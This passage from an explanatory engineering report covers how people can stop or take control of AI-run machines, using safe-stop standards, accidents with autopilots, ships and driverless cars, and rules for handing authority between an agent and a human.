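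In the United States, the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 gives minimum times for diagnosing an event and for carrying out the response. The NRC also compares the time available with the time required. Engineers calculate the time available from the physics of the accident. They estimate the time required by breaking the task into steps, and check the estimate with real crews in a simulator. For manual actions during a fire, NRC guidance calls for an extra margin, because crews differ and a rehearsal cannot reproduce conditions such as thick smoke.

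The nuclear approach suits the guard's problem better than the driving studies because it counts diagnosis and walking as part of the task. But it assumes licensed operators who train for these events. If regulators won't rely on these operators for the first half hour, a designer needs good evidence before relying on a guard for the first ten minutes.

### Will the guard be in time?

The comparison between time required and time available applies to any machine that might need a person. Starting from the takeover request, the design has to satisfy

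**T + E < H**

where *T* is a high percentile of the takeover time, *E* is the time the action needs to take effect, and *H* is the time to harm. If *T* is the 95th percentile, 95 out of 100 people in the guard's position would have taken the right action by then. People who never find the right action count as infinitely slow and stay in the sample.

Suppose the last running chiller in the guard's building stops as well. The server room is at 24°C when the alarm sounds, and its temperature rises by 1°C a minute. The servers must not exceed 36°C, which leaves 12 minutes before harm. A restart takes 3 minutes to have any effect, so the guard has 9 minutes to notice the alarm, understand it, reach the control and use it. When those 9 minutes run out, the room is only at 33°C and may not seem to be in immediate danger, but a later restart would not keep the servers within their limit.

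Suppose a designer tests ten guards, who take 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 10 and 13 minutes. (These numbers are invented, but their distribution follows that of the driving data.) Two of the ten would let the servers overheat, even though putting the average of 6 minutes into the formula gives 6 + 3 = 9, which appears to leave 3 minutes to spare. For the slowest guard, cooling would return after 16 minutes, when the room would have reached 40°C. Improving the average would not necessarily help, because the same two guards would still fail if the eight faster ones each saved a minute.

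Small changes to the plant can matter more than anything the guard does. If the alarm sounds only at 28°C, the guard has 5 minutes instead of 9, and even the average guard is too late. If the guard first switches the chiller off and on again and starts a five-minute protective timer, the restart takes 8 minutes to have an effect, leaving only 4 of the original 12 minutes for everything else. Time spent phoning the engineer also comes out of the 9 minutes. The designer can gain time by raising the alarm earlier, making the restart faster or slowing the rise in temperature, for example by automatically reducing the servers' workload.

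The right percentile depends on how serious the harm would be. A manager might accept a 1-in-20 chance of a damaged server if alarms are rare, but not the same chance of a death. High percentiles are also hard to establish, because a trial with ten guards gives almost no information about the slowest person in a hundred. A designer who can't measure how long the slowest people take needs a large margin instead.

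If the inequality still fails for the people who will be on site, the designer can't count on them to prevent the harm. The machine has to reach a safe state by itself, as Regulation 157 requires of a car whose driver does not respond. For the cooling plant, that could mean starting a backup chiller or shutting down the servers in an orderly way before the room reaches 36°C, whether or not the guard has answered the alarm.

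## Safe-stop options and what each one does

If a machine has to reach a safe state by itself, its designer must decide what that state is and how to get there. The guard looking at the red button on the plant-room wall has a similar problem, because "stop" could mean any of three things. Stopping the agent prevents new commands from arriving. Stopping the process brings the pumps and chillers to rest in a sensible order. Removing power makes every motor halt at once or coast, but hot things stay hot and anything a motor was holding up may fall.

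### Stopping the agent alone

In the guard's building, the agent has already stopped, and one chiller is running at the last setting it received. That setting suited the demand at 3 a.m. but may be far too low by mid-morning, when the offices are full, and no controller is left to raise it.

In a moving car, shutting down the agent without handing control to something else can cause a crash within seconds. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. According to an account of the federal investigation quoted in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing, tiny rounding errors could make a diagnostic check wrongly report a mismatch in the car's position data. The automated driving system shut down while the car was moving, and the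 car struck the sign within 2.5 seconds. A button marked "stop AI" has the same weakness unless something else takes control when a person presses it.

### Stop categories and the emergency stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises them:

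- **Category 0** cuts power to the *actuators*, the motors and cylinders that make the machine move, immediately.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the machine slows down under control, then cuts it.
- **Category 2** also slows the machine under control, but leaves the power on afterwards.

Cutting the power immediately isn't always the fastest way to stop a machine. A heavy fan can coast for some time, and *Definitions*, in Schneider Electric's product documentation, warns people to stay out of the machine's working area until it stops. A robot arm may also leave its programmed path in a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, because each joint brakes as fast as it can, whereas a category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. Category 1 is therefore better for an arm reaching between glass flasks, as long as the arm's controller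 still works.

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is the standard for the emergency stop button. A single human action must trigger the stop, which must be category 0 or 1. The stop must work at all times and override every other function, but it must not interfere with protections such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person. After someone presses the button, no start command may work on the stopped equipment until a person deliberately resets the button, and the reset must not start the machine.

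ISO also requires a design that lets a person decide whether to press the button without having to consider what will happen next. A frightened non-specialist needs this, so the designer has to make sure that the stop creates no new hazard and needs no follow-up. The red button in the guard's building fails this test if it stops the chillers while the servers keep running, because the guard would have to weigh a trapped hand against an overheating server room before pressing it.

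Under the standard, each button normally stops the whole machine, but a designer can divide the machinery among several buttons if stopping all of it would create additional hazards. Each button must then make clear which part it stops. A button beside each fan could stop that fan so that someone can free a sleeve from its belt, while the rest of the plant keeps cooling the servers.

Fire crews also need to know that, according to ISO, an emergency stop does not count as protection against an unexpected start. Before anyone reaches into the machine, someone has to switch off its supply and lock the switch off.

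For driverless cars, the equivalent goal is the *minimal risk condition*, the stable, stopped state a vehicle reaches when it cannot continue its trip. California's April 2026 regulations require companies to describe how their cars reach this state, and how a car without a driver makes a controlled stop if a failure leaves the automation unable to make one. A stopped car can still be in the way. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars standing in the road.

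### A stop that works without the agent

The guard's red button has to act on the equipment directly, for example through a relay that cuts power to the motors and blocks new commands. If the button instead sent the agent a message asking it to shut the plant down, a crashed agent would never process the message, and a running agent that had misread the situation might process it and then restart a pump. ISO requires the stop to override everything else in every operating mode, which rules out that design.

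Chemical plants extend this principle to automatic protection. IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industries, covers *safety instrumented systems*. These have their own sensors, logic unit, and valves or switches, and they bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. They must be separate enough from the ordinary control system that its failure does not disable them. The synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi and the research reactor at Purdue kept their protective systems in place while an AI was in control.

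The protective system also has to have its own sensors, separate from the agent's. The trouble in the guard's building began with a faulty temperature reading, and a protective system that used the same sensor would get the same wrong reading as the agent. A separate temperature switch in the server room, wired to start the backup chiller, would work regardless of what the agent had concluded.

EU law allows a learning system to handle the protection too, but treats this as high-risk. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires a third party to assess any safety component that uses machine learning and whose behaviour can evolve by itself. A temperature switch is much easier to check, and a technician can test it in an afternoon.

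### When stopping is the hazard

ISO 13850 does not apply to machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. An aircraft in flight is the clearest example. Ventilation is less obvious, because whether to stop a fan depends on what it is doing. During a fire, a single switch for all the fans would stop the ordinary ones, which can spread smoke through the building, but it would also stop any that are keeping smoke out of the stairwell people are using to escape.

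A stationary car can become dangerous if its safe-stop procedure includes moving. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, throwing them into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then moved again and dragged them about 20 feet. In its recall report to the US road safety agency, Cruise said the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and had tried to pull the car over out of traffic.

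Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, since a car stopped in a live lane may cause another one. In this case, staying put was safer because a person was under the car, which only a look underneath would have shown. The emergency-stop rule for machinery would have kept the car from moving again until someone reset it. Applying that rule to cars would block more lanes, which seems acceptable after any collision with a person or an unidentified object. California's regulator revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. The California State Assembly paper notes that Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver.

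### Stopping a laboratory in mid-experiment

Cutting the power stops a laboratory robot quickly, but any chemical reaction under way continues. A hotplate or oil bath stays hot and keeps heating the flask. If the power cut also turns off the thermometer, nobody can see how far the temperature rises.

Reactions that produce heat are the most dangerous to interrupt this way. They usually run faster as they get warmer, which produces still more heat. If the cooling can't remove that heat quickly enough, the temperature keeps climbing by itself, which chemists call *thermal runaway*. Thermal runaway destroyed the T2 Laboratories plant in Florida in 2007 and killed four people. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that the reactor had probably lost sufficient cooling. A laboratory flask holds far less material, but cutting the power can stop its cooling too.

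Chemists often control such a reaction by adding one ingredient slowly while stirring, so that each portion reacts before the next arrives. If the stirrer stops while the pump continues, unreacted material collects in the flask. Someone who later switches the stirrer back on may mix it all at once, which can be more dangerous than the stop itself.

The robot arm has a different problem because it may be holding something. A gripper that opens when it loses power will drop a vial of solvent. ISO notes that some auxiliary equipment, such as magnetic clamps, may have to keep running during an emergency stop, and the same reasoning applies to a gripper.

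For a typical heat-producing reaction, a sensible stop would halt the ingredient pumps and heaters, keep the stirrer, cooling and fume extraction running, and hold the robot arm still with its grip closed. This would probably ruin the sample, and the contents of open bottles might spoil or give off vapour until someone closed them. This stop doesn't suit every reaction, because some mixtures become unstable if left half-made. In those cases, a chemist may want to finish adding an ingredient or pour in something that ends the reaction.

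Laboratories are harder to protect than cooling plants because their work changes. A robot may mix harmless dyes one day and run a violent reaction the next, while the label on the stop button stays the same. Each experiment therefore needs its own stop sequence. A reasonable rule would be that the agent cannot start an experiment until a chemist has approved the stop sequence and a local controller has stored it and can run it without the agent. A display on the door could then show a firefighter how long the experiment will remain safe once stopped.

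### Four options for the guard

A cooling plant can offer a short list of safe-stop options. The durations below are illustrative, and the last one comes from the earlier example of the overheating server room.

| Option | What happens | What it costs | How long it stays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Equipment keeps its last settings | Wasted energy, or too little cooling as demand changes | Perhaps until morning |
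| Fall back to a simple controller | A thermostat program runs the chillers | Higher energy use | Days or longer, if sensors and equipment work |
| Controlled shutdown | Servers save their work and switch off, then the chillers stop | Lost computer services and a slow restart | Until someone restarts it |
| Cut power to the plant | Pumps and chillers stop; servers keep running | Possible damage to servers and chillers | 12 minutes |

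Holding is the default if the designer does nothing, and it can look like normal operation. It gives people time to act, but it needs a time limit, after which the plant switches to another option automatically. Cutting the power is right when someone is caught in a machine or water is reaching the electrics. The power cut should also trigger an orderly shutdown of the servers, since the guard may not think to start one.

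For most agent failures, the simple controller is the best first choice, and engineers have used it for years. In 2018, DeepMind and Google let an AI system control the cooling of several Google data centres. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors and chose new settings. The local control system checked each instruction against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could switch from AI control back to the plant's earlier fixed rules at any time. DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30%, so a night on the old rules would use more electricity but still keep the servers cool.

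A fallback thermostat program that relies on the broken sensor will also control the building incorrectly, so it should use a different sensor or compare several. A fallback that nobody has used for years may have stopped working unnoticed, so the building engineer should switch to it regularly, during the day, when someone who understands the plant can watch what happens.

### The passenger's button

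An aircraft cannot use any of these options for long. It can hold its course only until it runs out of fuel or reaches a mountain. Garmin's Autoland gives a passenger a way to land the aircraft if the pilot collapses. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the system is available on more than 15 models.

The Air Current, an aviation news service, traces the idea to a 1999 Learjet crash. The cabin lost pressure, and the aircraft flew for nearly four hours with unresponsive pilots before crashing. All six people on board died, including the golfer Payne Stewart.

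The Autoland button sits behind a guard, within reach of the passengers, and some aircraft have several. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's safety notice *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) describes what happens when someone presses it. The system first waits up to 10 seconds, depending on the aircraft, so that someone can cancel an accidental activation. It then sends the emergency transponder code and a mayday call, and looks for a suitable airport within 200 nautical miles or the range of the remaining fuel. Unless terrain is close, it flies straight and level for 25 seconds before turning, to give controllers time to move other traffic. It flies the approach, lands and brakes to a stop on the runway. On some aircraft it also shuts down the engines.

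When Garmin Autoland activates, the cockpit screens change so that passengers can understand them. Plane & Pilot's *The Garmin Autoland Activation Sequence* describes instruments with plain labels such as "speed" and "altitude" beside a simplified map. The screens tell passengers to keep their hands and feet away from the controls, which also reassures them that they don't have to help fly. *Emergency Autoland* (Franklin, 2021), written for the European regulator, adds that the controls move by themselves and a foot resting on a rudder pedal could get in the way. After landing, the screens explain how to open the door.

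Pressing either the red autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke or the key marked "AP" once cancels the system. A pilot who recovers can take over immediately, but a panicking passenger could also switch off the only thing flying the aircraft. A Garmin executive told The Air Current that the company designed the passengers' touchscreen partly to keep their hands away from the red button. Garmin said in its launch announcement that if someone cancels the system by accident, the display shows passengers how to switch it back on.

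Autoland can take over for a missing pilot but can't fix a fault in the aircraft. According to the *Emergency Autoland Overview* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, it does not detect other traffic or follow controllers' instructions. If it loses GPS, it keeps flying straight and does not try to land until the signal returns. It will not abandon a landing if the runway is blocked. It also needs working Garmin avionics, so unlike a plant's protective system, it is not independent of the equipment that might be at fault.

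### The first real activation

On December 20, 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. According to its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, and both pilots put on their oxygen masks (AIN, *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*).

Autoland started without anyone pressing the button. When an aircraft with the system loses pressure, an emergency descent mode takes it down, by default to 15,000 feet. If the pilots haven't switched that mode off by then, Autoland starts. The pilots left the system engaged. The operator cited cloud, mountains, ice, the unknown cause of the pressure loss and the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function". It said the pilots monitored the flight and were ready to take over if anything went wrong. Autoland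 chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed there safely.

On the way, Autoland's synthetic voice repeatedly announced "pilot incapacitation", but both pilots were conscious. Another pilot heard one of them, apparently speaking through a mask, say on the emergency frequency that they had lost cabin pressure. The tower controller still treated the King Air as having no working radio. The Air Current reports that the pilots said they could communicate only on the emergency frequency, and someone else on the radio remarked that they would have to cancel Autoland to change frequency. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* relays a local television report that the fire department was puzzled that neither man needed treatment.

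The announcement was misleading because the preset main position report includes the words "pilot incapacitation" whatever triggered the landing, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's list of messages. The system had detected low cabin pressure and had no direct evidence about the pilots' condition. Announcing the trigger, such as "cabin pressure lost, automatic landing in progress", would have been accurate and more useful to the controller.

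Garmin and the regulators also assumed in their safety argument that no pilot could fly. A passenger alone in the cabin has little chance of landing safely, so a system can improve the odds without being as reliable as an airliner's automatic landing equipment. On that basis, Garmin certified Autoland to a lower standard, which made it affordable for small aircraft. The argument is weaker when two capable pilots are on board, as they were in the King Air, although they faced a serious emergency and the landing succeeded. The aircraft's flight manual restricts Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, but the operator relied on the pilots' legal authority to depart from the rules in an emergency. The FAA opened an investigation.

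The designer of the guard's panel can use the same comparison. A button that starts a complete automatic response has to do better than the guard would, but it doesn't have to match the building engineer. So once the engineer arrives, the panel should let them take over part of the job without cancelling the rest, whereas the King Air pilots could not take over the radio without cancelling the whole automatic response.

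The evidence for Autoland is still thin. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only this one recorded activation in a real emergency as of October 2026. That activation shows that the system can land an aircraft outside tests, but no untrained passenger has yet had to find the button, press it and then leave the controls alone.

### Should a non-specialist get only a stop?

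There is a strong case for giving the guard only a stop control. Stopping is a single action, which suits someone whose attention has narrowed, and the designer can make its result predictable. A mistaken stop usually costs money, but a mistaken start can injure someone working on the machine. Herrmann's levels of intervention also support this choice, since a pause requires the least knowledge of the system.

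Aircraft show the limits of this argument. On October 4, 2024, the pilot of an older King Air without Autoland had a cardiac arrest at about 20,000 feet. Wilder (2026), in *NTSB*, an article on the US accident investigators' final report, reports that the only passenger, who had no pilot's certificate, attempted resuscitation and then called air traffic control. Controllers explained how to navigate and operate the aircraft, and the passenger landed it in Bakersfield, California, without damage. The pilot died. In 1996, a controller who was also a flight instructor talked a passenger down in a small floatplane. According to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, it landed hard and was substantially damaged, and one of the two people on board was slightly injured. These passengers managed far more than a stop, but their cases are a poor basis for expecting other people to do the same,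 because they had expert help by radio and because such successes attract more attention than failures.

On the ground, someone may need to move the machine after it stops. A driverless car that stops across a fire station's exit keeps its passengers safe but endangers people waiting for the fire engine. A 2024 California law provides for remote operators to immobilise a car and for emergency officials to move it or have it moved.

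The choice depends on whether the stopped state will stay safe until a trained person can arrive or take over remotely. If a laboratory robot can stand still all night and the technician arrives at eight, the guard only needs a way to stop it. If the servers will overheat in 12 minutes and the engineer lives 40 minutes away, a panel with only a stop gives the guard no way to prevent the overheating.

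In that case the guard needs a button that starts something, such as "restore basic cooling". It should start the backup chiller under the simple controller and leave the protective timers and valve positions to the machine. It must not override an emergency stop that someone has pressed in the plant room, because that person may still have a hand in the fan. Similarly, if a car has to move after a collision, the car or a remote operator can do the driving, but only after someone at the scene has looked underneath.

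## Who has control: modes, transfer and mode confusion

A button such as "restore basic cooling" helps only if it does what the guard expects. On many machines, the effect of a button depends on the *mode*, a setting that determines what the machine does by itself and how it responds to input. *Mode confusion* occurs when a person misjudges what a machine will do because they are wrong about which mode it is in. It has contributed to fatal accidents involving trained pilots and sailors.

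### A plant with four modes

Suppose the guard's panel has a single button marked CONTROL, and the cooling plant is always in one of four modes.

| Mode | What sets the equipment | Effect of pressing CONTROL | What can happen by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The agent | Switches to Manual | A sensor fault switches the plant to Hold |
| Hold | Nothing; the last settings stay | Restarts the agent | After 30 minutes, the plant switches to Basic |
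| Basic | A thermostat program | Restarts the agent | Nothing |
| Manual | The person at the panel | Restarts the agent | After 10 minutes without input, the agent restarts |

Each rule would make sense to the engineer who wrote it. Someone who presses the button in Hold has presumably dealt with the fault and wants the agent back. The ten-minute limit is there in case someone takes control and then forgets about it.

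The guard's picture is simpler. Either the computer has control or the guard does, and the button swaps them. The picture works until something goes wrong:

1. The agent is running, and the guard believes the computer has control.
2. A sensor fails and the plant switches to Hold. The panel beeps, but the guard cannot see that the agent has stopped.
3. The guard presses CONTROL to take over. The faulty sensor happens to be giving normal readings again, so the agent restarts. The guard now believes the agent is locked out.

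The guard pressed the button to stop the agent and started it instead. Someone who then reaches into a stationary fan could lose a hand if the agent turns it on. Pressing the button again puts the plant in Manual while the guard thinks the computer has taken over again, so the mistake continues.

### Pushing against the autopilot

On February 11, 1991, an Airbus A310 of the former East German airline Interflug broke off its approach to Moscow and began to climb on autopilot. *Recommendations*, from France's accident investigation agency, the Bureau Enquetes-Accidents, summarizes what followed. The pilot thought the nose was too high and pushed the control column forward. This moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tailplane, to bring the nose down. The autopilot was still set to fly its planned climb, so it tilted the whole tailplane to bring the nose up.

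When the aircraft reached the selected altitude, the autopilot changed mode and disconnected because of the force on the column. The crew suddenly had manual control of an aircraft with its tailplane set about 12 degrees nose-up and its engines at high power, which raised the nose further. The elevators were too weak to counter the combined effect of the tailplane and engines. The aircraft stalled three times before the pilot regained control by reducing power. It then landed safely.

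Pushing the control column on these aircraft could have opposite effects, depending on height and autopilot mode. According to an NTSB (1994) letter to the FAA about the closely related A300, a force of about 33 pounds on the column disconnected the autopilot above 1,500 feet. Below that height, in the landing and go-around modes, the autopilot stayed on and moved the tailplane against the pilot. This movement was almost silent, whereas the aircraft made a distinctive sound when pilots adjusted the tailplane themselves. The operating manual warned pilots against overriding the autopilot, but a pilot who believes it is off will not think the warning applies.

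The letter followed a similar struggle in April 1994, when a China Airlines A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. Ten months earlier, Airbus had published a modification that would let pilots disconnect the autopilot above 400 feet by pushing on the controls. France's aviation authority ordered a modification to the flight control computers in August 1994, according to a copy of the Japanese accident report hosted by the University of Bielefeld.

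In January 1995, the Bureau Enquetes-Accidents recommended that pilots have priority over automatic systems in all circumstances. The autopilot could disconnect when the pilot opposed it, or the cockpit could clearly warn the crew of the conflict. A design for an untrained person probably needs both, because a machine that disconnects at any push can also be disconnected by accident. The same document describes a crash in Siberia in March 1994 that killed all 75 people on board. The captain had let his son sit in a pilot's seat, where the boy turned the control wheel and overrode the autopilot. The aircraft kept rolling further, and at first the pilots did not understand why.

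### Two meanings in one window

On the Airbus A320, pilots used the same knob and display window to set either the angle of descent or the vertical speed, depending on the mode. The window showed the angle in degrees and the vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute, so a descent at 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a descent at 3,300 feet per minute as "-33".

On the night of January 20, 1992, an Air Inter A320 was approaching Strasbourg with no visibility. The captain had planned a descent of 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet per minute. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993), the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute. It hit a mountain about 45 seconds after the descent began, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

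Investigators thought it highly probable that the crew had confused the two modes, but they could not prove it and did not completely rule out a faulty button or a corrupted value. The crew also missed other chances to notice the steep descent. FAA's *Airbus A320-111* reports that the two pilots communicated poorly and concentrated on their sideways position, and that the airline had not fitted a ground proximity warning system.

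The cockpit showed the active mode beside the number and on the main flight display. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) criticised such indications for being small groups of letters and figures that pilots had to look at directly and decode. A crew that only glanced at them could misread them. The display was later changed to show "-3300" for vertical speed.

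A building panel has the same flaw if "12" can mean either chilled water at 12°C or a valve that is 12% open. Units beside the number would help, but separate controls would be safer for a guard who does not know which values are normal.

### Steering that moved to another console

A ship can have several steering stations, and its crew can lose track of which one is in command. Before dawn on August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was entering the busy Singapore Strait. The captain noticed that the sailor at the helm was struggling to manage both steering and speed, according to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*. At 5:19 a.m., the captain ordered a second sailor, at a console called the lee helm, to take over the throttles.

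During the transfer, the crew accidentally moved the steering to the lee helm as well. They also uncoupled the throttles, so each controlled only one propeller. The helmsman found that the wheel no longer worked and reported a loss of steering. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman pulled back only the left throttle, and the ship turned left more sharply. A third station, at the stern, then took control of the steering. Its rudder setting was 33 degrees left, so the rudder swung hard left. Five minutes after the captain's order to split the controls, the destroyer collided with a tanker, and ten sailors died.

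The steering had worked throughout. According to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the ship was using a backup manual mode that removed a safeguard against accidental transfers. Soule explains in a blog post that any station could take control in that mode without the other station's acknowledgement. The NTSB attributed the collision mainly to poor Navy oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also found, in a passage gCaptain quotes, that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. The lee helmsman was on temporary assignment from a cruiser with a very different console.

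A similar transfer happened off Guyana in March 2024. NTSB's *Collision between Offshore Supply Vessel Jack Edwards and Cargo Vessel Julie C* (2025) recounts how the chief mate of the Jack Edwards, who was having trouble steering, asked for the ship's thrusters. The second mate went to another console to start them and took over the steering and engines without understanding what he had done. For 57 seconds, the chief mate's controls had no effect. The master guessed the cause and pressed an emergency button that returned control, but too late to avoid a collision. Two people suffered minor injuries.

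The second mate had more than 26 years' experience at sea, almost none of it with such touch screens. Taking control required a deliberate selection on the screen, two presses of a button, or one press of a button under a protective cover. These precautions can stop accidental contact from transferring control, but they do little to prevent errors by someone who misunderstands the button. Even after the master announced that control was back, the chief mate was unsure whether he had it.

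### Searching for mode confusion before anyone uses the machine

Designers can look for some of these traps systematically. Degani and Heymann (2002), in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, compare a *machine model* with a *user model*. The machine model lists every mode and every event that changes it. The user model is the simpler version that a user could come to believe from the display and the training material. The designer also lists the distinctions the user must make to do the job.

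The method runs both models through the same events and checks for three kinds of fault. The user model may give the wrong mode for the machine, omit a change that the user can trigger, or include a change that the machine will not make.

The guard's panel is small enough to check by hand. At the start, the plant is in Agent mode and the guard believes the computer has control, so the models agree. Two events are enough to create a mismatch. A sensor fault followed by a press leaves the agent running while the guard believes it is locked out, and so does a press followed by ten idle minutes.

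Now suppose the designer replaces the button with two and removes the ten-minute limit. TAKE CONTROL switches the plant to Manual from any mode, and RETURN TO AGENT works only in Manual. No sequence of presses, faults and delays then produces a mismatch, because the guard can believe "I have control" only in Manual and "the computer has control" only in the other three modes.

However, the check covers only the distinctions the designer has listed, and here it treats Hold and Agent as equivalent. In Hold, nothing adjusts the cooling to changing demand. If the guard needs to know this, the designer must add it to the list, and the design will fail the check again until the panel shows the difference.

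Larger machines have too many combinations to check by hand. Rushby (2002), in *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises*, used a *model checker*, a program that explores every state a finite model can reach, to study a known problem with the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. If a pilot adjusted the vertical speed while the aircraft was levelling off at its assigned altitude, the autopilot could stop levelling off and climb straight through that altitude. Given a model of the autopilot and a model of the pilot's expectations, the program found this sequence automatically.

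A successful check proves that no sequence of the modelled events leads to a mismatch between the two models, which testers could not establish by trying sequences one at a time. But the check cannot show that real people hold the assumed beliefs, look at the display or remember what they saw. The A320's window could also pass the check, because "-3.3" and "-33" are different symbols in a model even if they look similar in a dark cockpit.

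The user model is especially uncertain for non-specialists. An analyst can base a pilot's model on training manuals, but a guard may have no training. The designer would have to check several versions of the user model, based on what newcomers believe.

### A small authority layer around the agent

Both methods need a finite description of the machine, and an agent built on a learned model does not come with a short list of modes. Its actions may depend on hundreds of sensor readings and on what happened an hour ago. Retraining can change its behaviour without changing anything on the panel. It might cool the building in advance on some hot mornings but not others, and a guard could mistake this for two modes, although no engineer defined them. An engineer could summarise this behaviour as a few modes for the model checker, but any proof would apply only to the summary, and the agent might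 behave differently.

A practical remedy is to put a small, fixed program between the agent and the equipment. This *authority layer* records who or what has control and passes on only that source's commands. The agent can ask the layer for control or offer to give it up, but it cannot change the layer's rules. Engineers can check every state of the layer, however complicated the agent is, and they don't have to repeat the check after the agent is retrained.

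Every command to the equipment has to go through the layer. If the agent can also change settings through the building's scheduling software, the panel may show "Manual" while the agent is still moving valves. The layer also has to keep working when the agent's computer fails, as an emergency stop must.

This arrangement determines who may send commands, but the agent can still send bad ones while it has control, so the plant needs its separate protective system. The guard may also need to know what the agent intends to do next, which a list of authority states cannot show.

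When the guard presses TAKE CONTROL, the layer could lock out the agent and start the thermostat program. The building engineer could have a separate control for setting the equipment by hand.

### Rules for transferring control

The accidents suggest rules that the authority layer can enforce. No single experiment supports all of them, but each rule would block at least one of the failures described above.

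1. **Only one holder at a time.** The layer accepts commands from the holder and rejects all others. If a designer divides control, for instance between steering and thrust, each part needs its own holder and its own label. The emergency stop remains available to everyone.

2. **An explicit offer and an explicit acceptance.** The agent says what it is handing over, and it remains in control until someone accepts. If it has already failed, the simple controller takes over in the meantime. Silencing the alarm does not count as acceptance. A transfer between two people also needs a response from both.

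3. **A visible holder.** Every panel shows in words who has control, as does a display beside the equipment. "Agent locked out. Basic cooling running." is clearer than a lit button marked AUTO. A firefighter at a driverless car similarly needs confirmation that it is in manual mode.

4. **No silent re-engagement.** The agent cannot resume because a sensor has recovered, a timer has run out or its computer has restarted. The person in control must release it deliberately, after checking that nobody is working on the machine.

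5. **A defined result if nobody accepts.** The offer has a deadline, after which the plant moves to a safe state by itself. The deadline must leave enough time for that action to take effect before harm occurs.

Merchant ships use a simple version of the second rule when changing from autopilot to hand steering. In MMA's *RFPNW Task 1.3.A*, a training standard for mariners, the sailor repeats the order, switches the mode, tests that the steering responds and announces, "She's in hand steering." The test would have been useful on the Jack Edwards. A cooling plant's panel could likewise confirm that a chiller has responded to the new controller.

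In heavy traffic, poor visibility and other dangerous conditions, US rules also require that the crew be able to take manual control immediately and have a competent person ready to steer, according to FindLaw (2025). A building with one guard on patrol cannot keep a competent person ready to take over, so the fifth rule matters more there.

The offer-and-acceptance rule needs an exception for emergencies. If the agent is about to start a fan with someone's hand in it, the guard must be able to take control without the agent's agreement. Taking control from another person is riskier, because that person may be relying on having it. Emergency transfers between people should therefore be possible but sound an alarm at both stations. On the Jack Edwards, the master's ability to take control back was valuable, but it was dangerous that the second mate could take control without the chief mate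 noticing.

### How computer-using agents transfer control

The same problem arises in a milder form with agents that work in web browsers and other software. Feng, Kim and colleagues analysed 22 systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025). They distinguished *interruption*, in which the user pauses or stops the agent, from *takeover*, in which the user does the work directly.

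The systems differ in what the user takes over. In OpenAI's Operator and a browsing system called Orca, users can take control of the environment the agent is working in. In Cocoa, they can take over individual steps of the agent's plan. Cursor, a programming tool, has an auto-run setting that lets the agent approve its own actions, and users can set rules for when it must ask.

Feng and colleagues ask whether an agent that is stopped partway through an action should abort at once, finish the current step or undo recent changes. A half-completed web form can often wait while the user decides, but a half-completed chiller start may not be able to, and no command can restore the temperature of a room that has already overheated. A plant designer therefore has to choose separately for each action.

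Operator and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent also have a *watch mode* for sensitive websites, in which the user has to supervise directly. Feng and colleagues warn that users may become complacent or distracted while supposedly watching. The agent normally takes regular screenshots but pauses them in this mode. The pause protects privacy, but it also means the agent has not seen what the person did. It needs to inspect the current state before it resumes control, or it may act on outdated information. In a plant, sensors can keep recording while the agent is locked out, so there is usually no reason to accept this gap.

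Unlike the guard, users of these agents usually started the task themselves and already know how to use a browser. The 22 systems provide useful examples of controls, but the analysis did not measure how well people take over.

### When should control change hands?

The transfer rules define how control moves, but not when a takeover is worthwhile. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) treats that question as a calculation of costs. Its model resembles the authority layer. Either the human or the agent has control at any moment, and once the human has it, the agent can regain it only if both agree.

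Suppose the agent has control. Let *D* be the expected future cost of leaving it in control minus the expected future cost under the human. Let *h* be the cost of the takeover itself, such as the mental effort, and *p* the probability that an attempted override leads to a transfer. An attempt saves *pD* on average, so it beats leaving the agent in control when

***pD* ≥ *h*, or *D* ≥ *h/p*.**

If attempting a takeover causes a loss of 2 units whether or not it works, and it always works, it is worth attempting once human control would prevent a loss of 2 units. If it works only a quarter of the time, human control must prevent a loss of 8 units.

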